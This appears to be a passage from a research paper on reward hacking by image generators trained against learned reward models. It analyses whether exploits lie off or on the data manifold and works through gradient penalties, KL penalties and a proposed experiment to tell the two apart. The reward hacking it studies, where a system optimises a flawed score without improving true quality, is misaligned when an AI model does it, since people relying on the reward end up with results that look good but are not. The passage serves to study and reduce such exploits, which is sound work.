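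The reason is short. Let u be Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction, and u⊥ its normal part. For small σ, the output f changes by about g · u, where g is the gradient. The average of (g · u)² is σ²‖g‖², and the average of (g · u⊥)² is σ²‖g⊥‖². Therefore

(response to normal noise) / (response to all noise) = ‖g⊥‖² / ‖g‖².

A reward model that hardly reacts to noise perpendicular to the data manifold must have a gradient with a small perpendicular component. The equation doesn't explain why training would produce such a model, since ordinary robustness training treats all directions alike.

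Srinivas and colleagues argue that robustness training mainly shrinks the off-manifold part of the gradient, g⊥, because fitting the labels doesn't depend on it. One kind of robustness training adds λ‖g‖² to the loss, which equals λ‖g∥‖² + λ‖g⊥‖². This penalty can shrink g⊥ freely, whereas shrinking g∥ would worsen the fit to the labels. In the plane, this training would leave the slope along the axis near 1 and reduce the slope of 0.5 across it to zero, as conservative training did. It would also shrink the leftover random weights in the theorem of Melamed and colleagues.

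Srinivas and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10 classifiers fit this argument. They estimated the tangent directions with an autoencoder and trained networks with three kinds of robustness objective at many strengths. Networks with little or no robustness training reacted more to normal noise than to tangent noise. As the strength increased, the reaction to normal noise fell first, while the reaction to tangent noise barely changed. Beyond a certain strength both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. Srinivas and colleagues have not rigorously proved that robustness training has this effect in general.

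Their argument supports retraining an evaluator more directly than smoothing a fixed one. Retraining with a gradient penalty removes the normal slope in the plane, whereas smoothing leaves it unchanged. In a real reward model, the normal component of the gradient might vary quickly from point to point and the tangent component slowly, so smoothing could suppress mainly the normal component. This is a guess, because Kim and Sim did not measure how much of the reward gradient was normal to the manifold before and after smoothing.

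### Why a penalty's success fits both views

A penalty on distance from the data also limits movement along the manifold, so it can stop on-manifold exploits too. Take the version of the plane example in which the true score peaks at x₁ = 2. Suppose the original outputs are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 along the axis and 0.01 across it, and training shifts all of them by (a, b). The reverse KL divergence is then a²/2 + b²/0.0002. Maximising the learned score a + 0.5b minus β times this divergence gives

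a = 1/β and b = 0.00005/β.

The penalty almost eliminates movement off the axis for any reasonable β. With β = 0.25, an output that starts at the origin ends at about (4, 0), with a true score of 1. With β = 0.5, it ends near (2, 0), where the true score reaches its maximum of 2. Anyone who tried several values of β and kept the best would conclude that the penalty had stopped the hacking, although the only serious exploit was on the manifold.

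The success of a better evaluator likewise doesn't show whether exploits lie on or off the manifold. Adding ArtifactReward made pictures more realistic, but an evaluator that detects extra limbs will penalise them whether or not they are common in the training data. New labels can correct the score anywhere, including in regions absent from the old evaluator's training data.

### A comparison that would separate the views

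A useful experiment would change one thing at a time, so that each remedy could act on only one kind of exploit. All runs would use reward gradients, the same generator and the same prompts, and people would rate the outputs without knowing which run produced each one.

| Change | If exploits are off-manifold | If exploits are on-manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise only movement normal to the manifold | True score improves at equal reward | Little change |
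| Penalise only movement along the manifold | Exploits remain | Exploits shrink as the penalty grows |
| Retrain the evaluator with a gradient penalty and the old labels | Exploits shrink | Exploits remain |
| Add new labels for ordinary pictures that the evaluator overrates | Little change | Exploits shrink |

The first two changes require a known manifold, such as the one for Stutz and colleagues' letters, because passing the gradient through a fixed generator's Jacobian only approximates the first change.

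The last two changes are possible with real pictures because they alter only the evaluator and don't constrain the generator. The gradient penalty would have to stay below the strength at which accuracy begins to fall, since a stronger one would also flatten the score along the manifold. The new labels should cover only unoptimised pictures. A control evaluator would receive the same number of new labels for randomly chosen ordinary pictures, to separate the effect of correcting particular errors from that of having more data.

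The retrained evaluators would score on different scales, so equal rewards would not mean equal amounts of optimisation. Researchers could instead save pictures throughout each run and compare human ratings at equal distances from the original generator's pictures. If the gradient penalty prevented most of the fall in ratings and the targeted labels added little, the exploits would be mainly off-manifold. The opposite result would favour the on-manifold view. If each change prevented part of the fall, the generator would be using both kinds of exploit, and researchers could tell from the saved pictures which came first.
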